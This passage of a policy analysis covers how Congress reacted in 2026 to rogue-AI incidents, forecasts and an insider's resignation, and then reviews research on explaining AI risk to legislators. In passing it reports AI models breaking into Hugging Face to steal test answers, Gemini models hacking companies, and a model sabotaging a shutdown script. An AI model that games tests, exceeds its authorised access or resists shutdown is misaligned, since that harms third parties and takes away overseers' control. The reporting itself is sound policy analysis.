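The break-in is the obvious difference between the two occasions. A forecast about losing control of AI is easier to quote to a company that has just lost control of some of its AI. But Hawley was hostile to the large technology companies in both years, and in 2026 he also had three forecasters instead of one and a much more public story. One letter isn't enough to separate these influences, but it suggests that an incident and a forecast can have more effect together than the forecast had alone.

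Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also pressed Senate leaders for a vote on their year-old bill to set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. In a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), they wrote that incidents of rogue agents had "removed lingering doubts" about what such agents could do. Neither senator can have had many doubts when they wrote the bill, so the phrase is a claim about their colleagues. On 15 September, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a new proposal from Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who had complained in 2024 that nobody could follow the experts. Senators told reporters that none of the bills was moving.

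By 4 September, before Coxon resigned, Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, and Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. They unveiled it on 23 September, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The bill would also create a federal agency for advanced AI. Breaking the ban would carry a prison sentence of up to 20 years, similar to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026). The resignation cannot have caused the bill, though it probably brought it more attention.

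Sanders used the resignation more directly, pointing to Coxon's post when he invited all senators to a private, hour-long briefing on 16 September (Curi, 2026, *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*). The speakers were the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who had investigated the Hugging Face incident. Cotra had written that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. Senators could therefore question someone who had examined the evidence and did not work for OpenAI, which few members had been able to do since July. Because the session was private, it is hard to know how many senators came or what they thought of it.

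The leaders who control the calendar were not persuaded. Johnson said on 15 September that AI companies "can self-police", and Trump called the fears a hoax. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reports that Republican senators did not discuss AI regulation in any depth at their policy lunch that day. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who was retiring, rejected the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to write the first rules. He seems to have accepted that the danger was real, but he did not reach Hawley's conclusion.

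### Whether the resignation produced the Senate talks

The strongest claim for the resignation's influence is that it largely motivated a bill Cruz was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota and John Thune, the Senate's Republican majority leader. LaCasse relays this claim from the news site Semafor, which attributed it to people with knowledge of the talks. They thought the bill was the only realistic chance of passing an AI safety law before the election. If they were right about the resignation, one insider's public warning brought the majority leader into negotiations within days.

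The bill predates Coxon's resignation. According to Reuters, Thune said in late July, more than a month before the resignation, that the bill had been in progress for some time. Aides told Roll Call that it built on a bill he and Klobuchar had got through committee in the previous Congress, which ended in January 2025. *Congressional stalemates take wind out of US digital policy sails* (Duball, 2026) reports that Senate Republicans also met Trump on 20 July to discuss a package of AI measures. That was a day before OpenAI's disclosure, so the July incident didn't start the Senate's work on AI either.

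Semafor's sources may have meant only that the resignation had made senators hurry. This is plausible, and on 10 September Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that the senators might introduce the bill within a week. But people in a negotiation have a reason to tell reporters that events demand a quick result, so their account of the motive deserves some caution.

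The new urgency did not produce agreement. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described arguments over how far the bill should go. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that senators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) adds that the draft would have overridden state laws. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed overriding them with a weak federal standard.

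On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar said the talks had stalled and the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said, "I'm frustrated by that." The talks stalled less than three weeks after the report of momentum. The three senators had not yet introduced the bill, so it had not reached the fourth of the five stages.

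Disagreements with Anthropic also held up the bill, according to Punchbowl, a news service that covers Congress. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays Punchbowl's report that the three senators had been almost ready to propose the bill. Anthropic wanted developers to be required to disclose risks publicly, and it opposed giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions.

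### The election and the December bills

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November and take control in January 2027. By the morning after the election, they had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*).

Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Voters passed more than 30 measures restricting data centres. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, sees a larger effect, arguing that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Both found that industry-funded campaign groups did poorly. Hashim reports that Leading the Future, the network that had targeted Alex Bores, lost the only competitive race it entered, in South Carolina.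 Members may now fear its money less and so have one less reason to avoid voting for a safety bill.

By 4 December, members had put forward three proposals stronger than any on offer in July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

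| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan | Adam Schiff | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Support | Democratic | Democratic | One Republican, Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power | Block dangerous models, with no binding safety standards | Approve each advanced model before release | Set standards, block release and limit how fast capabilities grow |

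The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. It would make developers liable when their models harm others in ways the developers did not intend. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, a long delay for a bill that is partly about the speed of AI progress.

The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden state laws for three years. The revised version leaves stronger state laws alone, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor, though Trahan says the two are still talking. Hashim, Irwin and Ford call the change on state laws remarkable, since none of the three proposals overrides stronger state laws.

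The rogue agents, the forecasts and the resignation were already public in mid-September, when the Senate's bipartisan draft still overrode state laws. The election came between that draft and the December proposals, and its result is the most likely reason for the change, because Democrats no longer needed to offer Republicans as much. The December proposals therefore support the view that politics decides legislation, even though their sponsors cite the summer's events to defend them.

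The executive branch again acted before Congress. By 4 December, a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though Congress had passed no audit requirement. California's bills had repeatedly lost their audit provisions, and the state's 2026 laws had taken only preparatory steps toward audits.

### Four explanations for the autumn

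The accumulation of events, the approaching election, the companies' own support for rules, and the reach of Coxon's post could each explain why Congress reacted more widely in September than in July.

The events may have had a cumulative effect, each making the next harder to dismiss. In July Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, told Fortune that the Hugging Face incident might not prompt regulation on its own, but that American officials had now had several "wake-up moments". Hawley's letter fits this explanation, since he quoted the forecast beside the incident. So does a letter that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organisations sent to Senate leaders on 16 September, arguing that the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers' accounts, "taken together", required binding standards (ARI, 2026). The signatories ranged from Common Cause to the Institute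 for Family Studies, which suggests that the combined evidence appealed to groups with little else in common.

Accumulation also fits earlier research finding that a single focusing event rarely creates an opportunity for new policy, but almost any reaction after a third event would fit the accumulation explanation. It would be easier to test if attention had risen steadily. Instead, members reacted strongly in late July, went quiet in August, reacted again in September and had stalled by the end of that month. The number of members on record and the number of bills they could revive do seem to have grown.

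The election gave members a reason to speak about AI but left them little time to vote on it. On 21 July the two chambers had 33 shared working days left in the year. On 16 September Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, called the window before the election "essentially shut". The lack of time explains well why nothing passed, but not why the July incident had faded by September while Coxon's warning drew a new reaction. Members could still post on X when Coxon resigned, although the Senate was in recess and the House was out.

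The calendar was not a complete barrier either. On 16 September the House passed a bill asking state regulators to consider making data centres pay the full cost of the new power they need, according to an Associated Press story on the same site that counted the 11 stalled bills. The bill addressed an effect of AI that voters saw in their electricity bills, while House leaders brought no bills about losing control of AI to a vote that week. This is among the clearest signs from 2026 that constituents' concerns influence which AI bills reach a vote. The difference in strength matters too, since having to consider a pricing standard is a much lighter requirement than an audit.

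The companies' support is harder to weigh. On 9 September, the week of the resignation, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and emailed congressional offices urging them to act. The following weekend, the heads of the leading AI companies seemed to agree on regulation. In most of the earlier cases, developers' consent made a law much easier to pass.

They did not agree on the text, however. Gold and Wu (2026) report in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* that OpenAI was the strongest supporter of the Senate talks, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. Anthropic's own draft bill, which leaked in October, disappointed some of the same critics. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER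 Act and thinks it might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now. Hashim advocates strong rules, but the leak does show that a company can warn of catastrophe and still resist powers meant to prevent it.

Company support may also have hurt the cause. When Trump dismissed the fears as a hoax, he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Kahn and Forlini describe an older form of the same suspicion, that a company warning about its model is also advertising it. Coxon was less open to this charge because he was leaving the AI industry.

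The last possible explanation is reach. Testimony often goes unnoticed outside the room, while Coxon's post reached members directly, and Sanders could send colleagues to it. But a viral essay about the Hugging Face incident, by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, had appeared a few days before the resignation, and Irwin quotes only Sanders and a House Democrat, Sam Liccardo, responding to the alarm about the incident that week. Reach alone therefore doesn't seem to have been enough to draw a Republican response. Republicans were probably responding in part to an insider giving up his job and a colleague publicly agreeing with him, but there is no comparable post by an outsider to test this against.

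The accumulation of evidence and the election together best explain legislators' response. The incidents gave insiders' warnings a weight that Saunders's had lacked in 2024, and the campaign encouraged members to make statements but left little time for votes. Neither explanation shows that many members changed their beliefs, because most of those who acted in September already had a bill.

### What the 2027 Congress could reveal

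All unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The morning after the election, Hashim expected a bill with tough safety standards and mandatory testing to pass within a few months. His forecast is specific enough to check by the summer. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, points out that Trump keeps his veto.

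If a strong bill passes, the margin will help explain why. Most Senate bills need 60 votes. The old Senate had 47 Democrats and allied independents, so supporters needed 13 Republicans. Hashim thought the Democrats might end up with 56 seats, which would reduce that to four. The election would then explain a 60-vote result better than any change of mind would, since the four Republicans could be ones who already favoured rules in 2026.

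Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, and 290 House members, including 29 Republicans if Democrats held 261 seats, the top of Hashim's range. Support on that scale would be hard to explain by party alone. Trump's signature would be harder to interpret, because he might sign after losing an election, after seeing new evidence, or after the companies stopped objecting.

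Returning members' positions would show more clearly than vote totals whether the 2026 evidence changed minds. If it did, Republicans who served in both Congresses, including those in safe seats, should back stronger rules than they did before. If elections caused the change instead, the new votes should come mainly from new members. Researchers would have to record each returning member's position now, before anyone can revise their account of it. They could start with the members who spoke after Coxon's resignation but had not signed on to any bill, such as Luna, and check whether any of them sponsors one.

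House Democrats are also considering a select committee on AI with the power to subpoena documents. It could obtain the logs that Casar's group asked OpenAI to publish and show members how often models had exceeded their limits. If the records were alarming and members who had been opposed then changed their positions, that would be strong evidence that legislators have to see a danger for themselves. The committee might never be created, because Democrats on existing committees may resist giving up authority over AI.

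What any law requires matters as much as whether it passes. The Hugging Face incident injured nobody, and earlier laws on forecast AI harms mostly required disclosure and checks. If legislators passed a licensing rule like the one in the MONITOR Act over developers' objections, that would be the clearest sign that forecasts and near misses can persuade them to do more than earlier cases suggest. A law limited to audits and incident reports would fit the older pattern. A serious accident in the meantime would make all of these tests harder to interpret, because members who had already made up their minds could say the accident convinced them.

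## How to explain a risk that has not yet caused harm

People warning legislators about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, have no disaster like Elixir Sulfanilamide to point to. They can instead use near misses, analogies with earlier technologies, demonstrations, test scores, forecasts and insider testimony. Any of these can make a danger easier to believe, but can also mislead legislators about its size. Most experiments on these kinds of evidence used members of the public, so they are only a rough guide to how legislators respond.

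### Near misses

A near miss can alarm people or reassure them, depending on how they see it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that had not happened underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that had almost happened took more precautions.

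Sandman (2014), a consultant on risk communication, is more pessimistic about the same researchers' work. He says that people who hear how lucky they were in a near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear nothing, and people who hear how well everyone coped take fewer. He thinks the reassured listeners are reasonable. A safety engineer knows roughly how many near misses occur for each accident, so more near misses mean more danger. Someone who doesn't know that ratio can treat every near miss as further evidence that the system copes.

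Nobody knows the ratio of near misses to disasters for AI agents, so a senator who hears that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and that nobody got hurt may conclude that such break-ins are survivable. Sandman advises proving the ratio, which is impossible here, and stressing luck. Stressing luck is honest only if luck played a part. There is some support for that, since two House members thought OpenAI had missed the attack while it was happening.

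### Analogies

When people hear a risk explained by analogy, they tend to expect it to turn out as the earlier case did. When Richard Blumenthal compared AI to a gold rush, he also concluded that nobody would pause. A comparison with nuclear power suggests licensing, while one with the Year 2000 bug suggests that precautions may have been a waste. Opponents can use analogies too. The R Street Institute's *Is AI doomsday another bust?* (2026) compares warnings about AI to the prediction that the world would end with the Mayan calendar in 2012.

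There is little evidence that analogies persuade. The closest experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), tested wording rather than analogies. Participants answered questions, including whether people might lose control of AI, before and after reading passages that described AI in humanlike terms. Any immediate effects were modest.

Analogies may work best when they draw on something the listener remembers. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with changing opinion and policy. They argue that it succeeded because viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the bombing of cities. If so, comparing AI to Three Mile Island will do little to persuade an aide born in 1998. It also helps to say where the comparison fails before an opponent does.

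### Demonstrations and scores

Demonstrations are meant to make a danger feel close, and there is now good evidence that a similar method can do this for the public. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses an AI model to help people write a story about an imagined event in their own lives. Participants first answer questions about their circumstances. The system then invents a plausible start to the event, predicts how it would affect them, and suggests text as they write.

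Two experiments compared a personal story from the system with an expert-written story on the same subject. The first, with 1,007 American adults, was about cuts to science funding, and the personal story illustrated them with a 14-month wait for a medical specialist. The second, with 894 participants, was about a cyberattack on satellites. The personal story made the risk feel closer than the expert-written one did, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second.

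Support for action changed less consistently. It rose by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites, enough to move a typical participant to about the 71st percentile of those who read the expert's story. For science funding the gain was 0.16, and the system did not do significantly better than having people write about something unrelated. Among people who already knew something about science funding, the effect on attitudes was near zero. A personalised demonstration may therefore work better on a legislator who has barely thought about AI agents than on one who has attended several hearings about them.

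But feeling that an event is close is not evidence that it is likely, because the same method could presumably make an invented danger feel just as close.

Test scores can help explain a risk that has not yet caused harm because they show how fast a capability is improving and when it reached each level. But listeners often misjudge trends, and Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments showing that even well-educated people underestimate exponential growth. A capability that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, and a presenter should do that calculation for the listener. Two or three results are not enough to establish a doubling time, however, and many AI tests yield only a few comparable results before models reach the top score. The direct evidence that scores change legislators' positions is weak.

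### Forecasts, and what happens when they fail

Legislators can use a forecast to judge how much to worry about a risk, which they cannot do from any incident. Opponents can also use the forecast against the forecaster later.

In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark tested how the wording of a forecast affects the forecaster's credibility when an unlikely event happens. In one experiment, 291 people read a volcanologist's forecast about whether lava would reach a certain distance. Depending on the group, the forecast was "unlikely", "20% likelihood", or one of these followed by the other in brackets. The lava then went that far. The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, but lost the least with the number alone and the most with the word alone. In two further experiments, the volcanologist again kept the most credibility when using numbers, whether a single figure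 or a range.

AI forecasters warn of events that they mostly think will not happen by a given date, and critics then point out that nothing happened. Rode and Fischbeck's *Apocalypse now?* (2021) examined dated predictions of climate catastrophe. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021), they found 79 made since 1970, and the dates of 48 had passed by the end of 2020. About 43% mentioned no uncertainty, and those forecasts tended to be more visible online. Forecasts made before and after 2000 both put the catastrophe a little over 20 years away on average.

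Rode and Fischbeck argue that a string of failures undermines trust in the underlying science. This is plausible, but they counted forecasts and did not measure anyone's trust. How much trust a forecaster ought to lose depends on what he or she said. Suppose a senator gives even odds to two experts, one who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2036 and one who sees none. If 2036 passes quietly, the chance that the first expert was right should fall only slightly:

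(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.47

A decade without a catastrophe would prove wrong an expert who had called one certain, but it is only weak evidence against an expert who put the chance at 10%. Legislators therefore have a fair reason to be impatient with such numbers. Rode recommends making small predictions first, so that people can check them. For example, a forecaster who predicts the number of break-ins by AI agents that companies will disclose next year can build up a record before anyone has to rely on the larger claim.

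Putting a date in a forecast's title also makes each revision look like a retreat or a panic, even though a good forecaster should revise when the evidence changes. The scenario *AI 2027* described AI agents automating AI research by 2027 and, in one of its endings, killing everyone by mid-2030. When the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario, moved some dates later, the Irish Examiner ran the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The group complained in January 2026 that press reports contained substantial errors. By November it had moved its forecasts sharply earlier again.

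Failing to warn of a risk can do more harm than a false alarm. According to *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond, but missed eruptions can severely and lastingly damage trust in institutions. Officials evacuated people from around the La Soufrière volcano in 1976 and no eruption followed, but the decision was later judged justified. Failures to warn, such as the one before New Zealand's Whakaari eruption in 2019, still attract criticism. The paper suggests presenting alerts as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that an alert doesn't look like a mistake when no eruption follows.

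### Insiders

An insider who gives up a salary and shares to issue a warning is probably sincere, but may still be wrong. People who resign over safety also tend to be the most worried, so a committee that hears only from them gets a skewed sample of staff opinion. It should ask insiders what they saw that others could verify. For example, others could check William Saunders's account of weak security at OpenAI, but not his 10% forecast.

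There is fairly good evidence that insiders influence legislators' public statements and bills about how insiders themselves are treated, but only weak evidence that they influence anything else legislators do.

### One risk put four ways

Suppose a researcher has ten minutes with an aide to a Senate committee and wants to explain the risk that AI agents will act beyond their operators' control. The researcher could open with an incident:

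> "In July OpenAI acknowledged that models it was testing had broken into another company to steal the answers to the test. In September Google said its Gemini models had hacked three companies' systems in May."

The Google case is on a list of the year's AI safety news compiled by Millar (2026), in *We Have Failed Our First Collective AI Safety Challenge*. Or the researcher could show a recording:

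> "The testers told this model to allow a shutdown. Watch it sabotage the shutdown script instead."

A test score would sound like this:

> "In April, a model got all the way through a British government test network for the first time. By December, two models were breaking into a much harder network on every completed run, one of them at a median cost of $168."

The last version is a forecast, with a number invented for this example:

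> "A specialist who studies these systems estimates a 20% chance that an AI agent acting against its instructions will cause more than $100 million in damage by the end of 2028."

| Version | What it leaves out | The question it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Incident | How many runs ended without trouble, and how close anyone came to serious harm | "Haven't they fixed it?" |
| Demonstration | That Palisade Research saw this in 7 of 100 runs, with a 2025 model, in a situation it had designed | "Did you set it up to do that?" |
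| Score | That the testers wanted the models to attack, and that nobody was defending the network | "Would it do that if nobody asked?" |
| Forecast | How the specialist arrived at 20%, and what other specialists think | "Where does that number come from?" |

The incident and the score complement each other. The score shows that models can break into networks, but not whether they would do it unasked. The incident shows that some have, though it may have been a fluke. The demonstration shows how often a model disobeyed, but it tested an older model and a small act of disobedience. The forecast is the hardest to defend alone and is more useful once the aide asks how bad things could get.

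Aides and legislators may also want different versions. In *Communicating Evidence-Based Information on Cancer Prevention to State-Level Policy Makers*, Brownson, Dodson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned briefs on breast cancer screening to 291 people. Legislative staff found a story with state figures most useful, while legislators preferred a brief built around the figures themselves. But across everyone in the trial, average ratings of the two styles were almost the same, according to *The effectiveness of evidence summaries on health policymakers and health system managers*.

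Both groups liked state figures. *Effectively communicating with local policymakers* (Dodson, Parks and colleagues, 2024) reports a later trial of four kinds of brief with 331 local officials. No format was best, but 92% of the officials said that local data were important when choosing what to work on. Only about 4% of those invited finished the survey, so the officials who did may be unusually keen on data. Even so, the researcher might spend one of the ten minutes on hospitals or power companies in the senator's state that already use AI agents.

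### Rules that ask less of a forecast

An aide who accepts that the risk is real may still doubt that it is likely enough to justify a costly rule. A conditional rule avoids part of that argument because it takes effect only when a model reaches a stated test result. Legislators who disagree about whether models will ever reach that result can still vote for the same bill.

A little algebra shows how much this helps. Let p be the chance that the danger becomes real, L the loss if it does, and C the cost of a rule that would prevent the loss. Acting now is worth it if

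p × L > C

Now suppose the rule waits for a test. The test detects a real danger in time with probability d and raises a false alarm with probability f. Waiting for the test is worth it if

d × p × L > C × [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

With a perfect test, d is 1 and f is 0, so the forecast p cancels out and the condition becomes L > C. With a realistic test, the forecast still matters, but less than it would without one. Suppose the loss is $100 billion, the cost is $10 billion, and a sceptic puts p at 5%. The sceptic would reject the rule today, since the expected benefit is $5 billion. If the test catches 80% of real dangers and gives false alarms 10% of the time, the conditional rule has an expected benefit of $4 billion and an expected cost of about $1.4 billion, so the sceptic would accept it. Someone who puts p at 30% also does slightly better with the conditional rule than by acting now.

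The weakness is d, the share of real dangers that the test catches in time. If d is only 10%, the sceptic's expected benefit drops to $0.5 billion, which is less than the rule's $1 billion cost. Tests may miss dangers because testers don't get the best out of a model, because a developer that runs its own tests has a reason not to look too hard, or because an ability appears suddenly between tests. Legislatures are also slow. A bill written early in 2026 could have made strict duties depend on a model breaking into Zero Energy, the British institute's hardest network. Models had done it by December, before most legislatures could have passed the bill. The rule would also still face a fight over cost, since companies will press hardest for an exemption when it is about to apply to them.

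Requirements to produce evidence depend even less on a forecast, because they are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. The evidence could also answer the aide's questions. Incident reports would show how often agents break their limits, especially if companies also had to report how many runs they had made. Ten escapes in a thousand runs is a far higher rate than ten in a billion, and Sandman's ratio can't be estimated without a count of near misses. Audits would let outsiders check whether the company had fixed the fault, and whistleblower protection would help if the company's account was false.

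These duties have gaps. A company can report only what it notices, and it may not disclose that promptly. OpenAI officials knew about a hijacked German website for weeks without disclosing it. Auditors depend on developers for access and usually for their fees. Employees see only part of a company, and a law that compensates them after they lose a job may not persuade many to risk losing one. Rules can also take years to come into force. The cyber reporting rule that followed the Colonial Pipeline attack was still not in force more than five years later.

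A reporting law can also produce a long list of harmless incidents, which legislators may find reassuring for the reason Sandman gives. Writing the two kinds of rule together, so that a stated rate of serious incidents triggers stricter duties, could partly address this. Both sides would then commit to an interpretation of the numbers before seeing them, though this would not help with a catastrophe that had no smaller incidents before it.

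### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

*Big bang, low bar* responds to a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editorial's complaint is that attention is limited, so warnings about extinction leave less of it for bias, job losses and fake images.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 adults in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, while a control group saw none. The catastrophe headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Respondents still thought AI was more able, and more likely,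 to cause immediate harms than a catastrophe.

The experiments showed no consistent sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms. In the first, catastrophe headlines increased belief that AI could cause immediate harm. In the second, people who read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The third and largest experiment showed no such drop.

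But the participants were members of the public reading headlines, and a person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can find time for hearings on both. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, institutions' agendas and regulators' attention.

State laws give some indirect evidence that warnings about extinction have not crowded out legislators' attention to present harms. By the end of 2025, most states had passed laws on deepfakes, but only two seem to have passed laws on catastrophic risks from frontier models, despite more than two years of prominent warnings about extinction. States might have passed even more laws on present harms without those warnings, but extinction does not seem to have taken over their agenda.

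### Familiar harms or the main worry

Trippenbach and colleagues think campaigners should lead with familiar harms. In October 2025 they tested 18 messages on 1,063 American adults, with three messages each on children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the best and worst in each set. Messages about jobs did best, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, but fourth of the six topics among people aged 18 to 24.

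The method ranks messages, so even the lowest-ranked one may persuade people. The test did not track whether respondents later signed a petition or contacted a representative. In focus groups, people cared about their jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility, so the most popular theme may not lead to political action. The test came before the Hugging Face break-in. Its authors work for campaigning and communications organisations with a stake in the strategy.

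ControlAI's experience suggests the opposite. It raised extinction in the first minutes of its briefings and got more than 100 British parliamentarians to support its statement. Both findings may be right, because a campaign that needs millions of people to care is different from a meeting where one legislator has set aside 45 minutes.

The choice of which harm to open a briefing with should probably depend more on the proposed law than on what the audience prefers to hear about. Opening with a familiar harm makes sense if the same law would also help with the unfamiliar one. Audits and incident reports for chatbots could later cover agents, but a rule about removing fake images will not. A campaigner whose main worry is extinction should also say so during the meeting, because an aide who later learns that the talk about children was a way to introduce a different concern has good reason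 to refuse another meeting.

### Honest persuasion

The most obvious temptation is to rely on vivid cases. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, and recommend telling stories of AI-related harm "regardless of how common they may be". A true story can still mislead listeners about how often such harm happens. An honest speaker gives the rate with the story, or says that nobody knows it, even though this weakens the effect.

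Probabilities can mislead by seeming more exact than they are. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, mocks the round numbers that AI researchers give for extinction and the journalists who repeat them without asking for evidence. He is right that journalists should ask, but people can at least tell more easily that a speaker is guessing from a round number than from a figure like "11.4%". Ranges did as well as single figures in the lava experiments, so a forecaster can say "somewhere between 5 and 25%" without obviously losing credibility, and can add what would change the estimate. Jones also lists loss of control among the fears that have not come true, but that was no longer quite accurate when he wrote it in October 2026.

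His larger charge, which members of Congress have also made, is that companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported in September that Republicans were dismissing the warnings as a money grab. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

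This is a good reply to the claim that marketing departments invented the fear. It doesn't show that the fear is justified, or that a company's statement about a particular model is free of salesmanship. Even a sincere executive can time and word a warning to suit the business. Advocates can reduce the problem by relying on test results from organizations that sell nothing, and by disclosing their own funding. Legislators can ask any company head who warns of catastrophe what legal power over the company's own models they would accept, and compare the answer with what the company's lobbyists are asking for.
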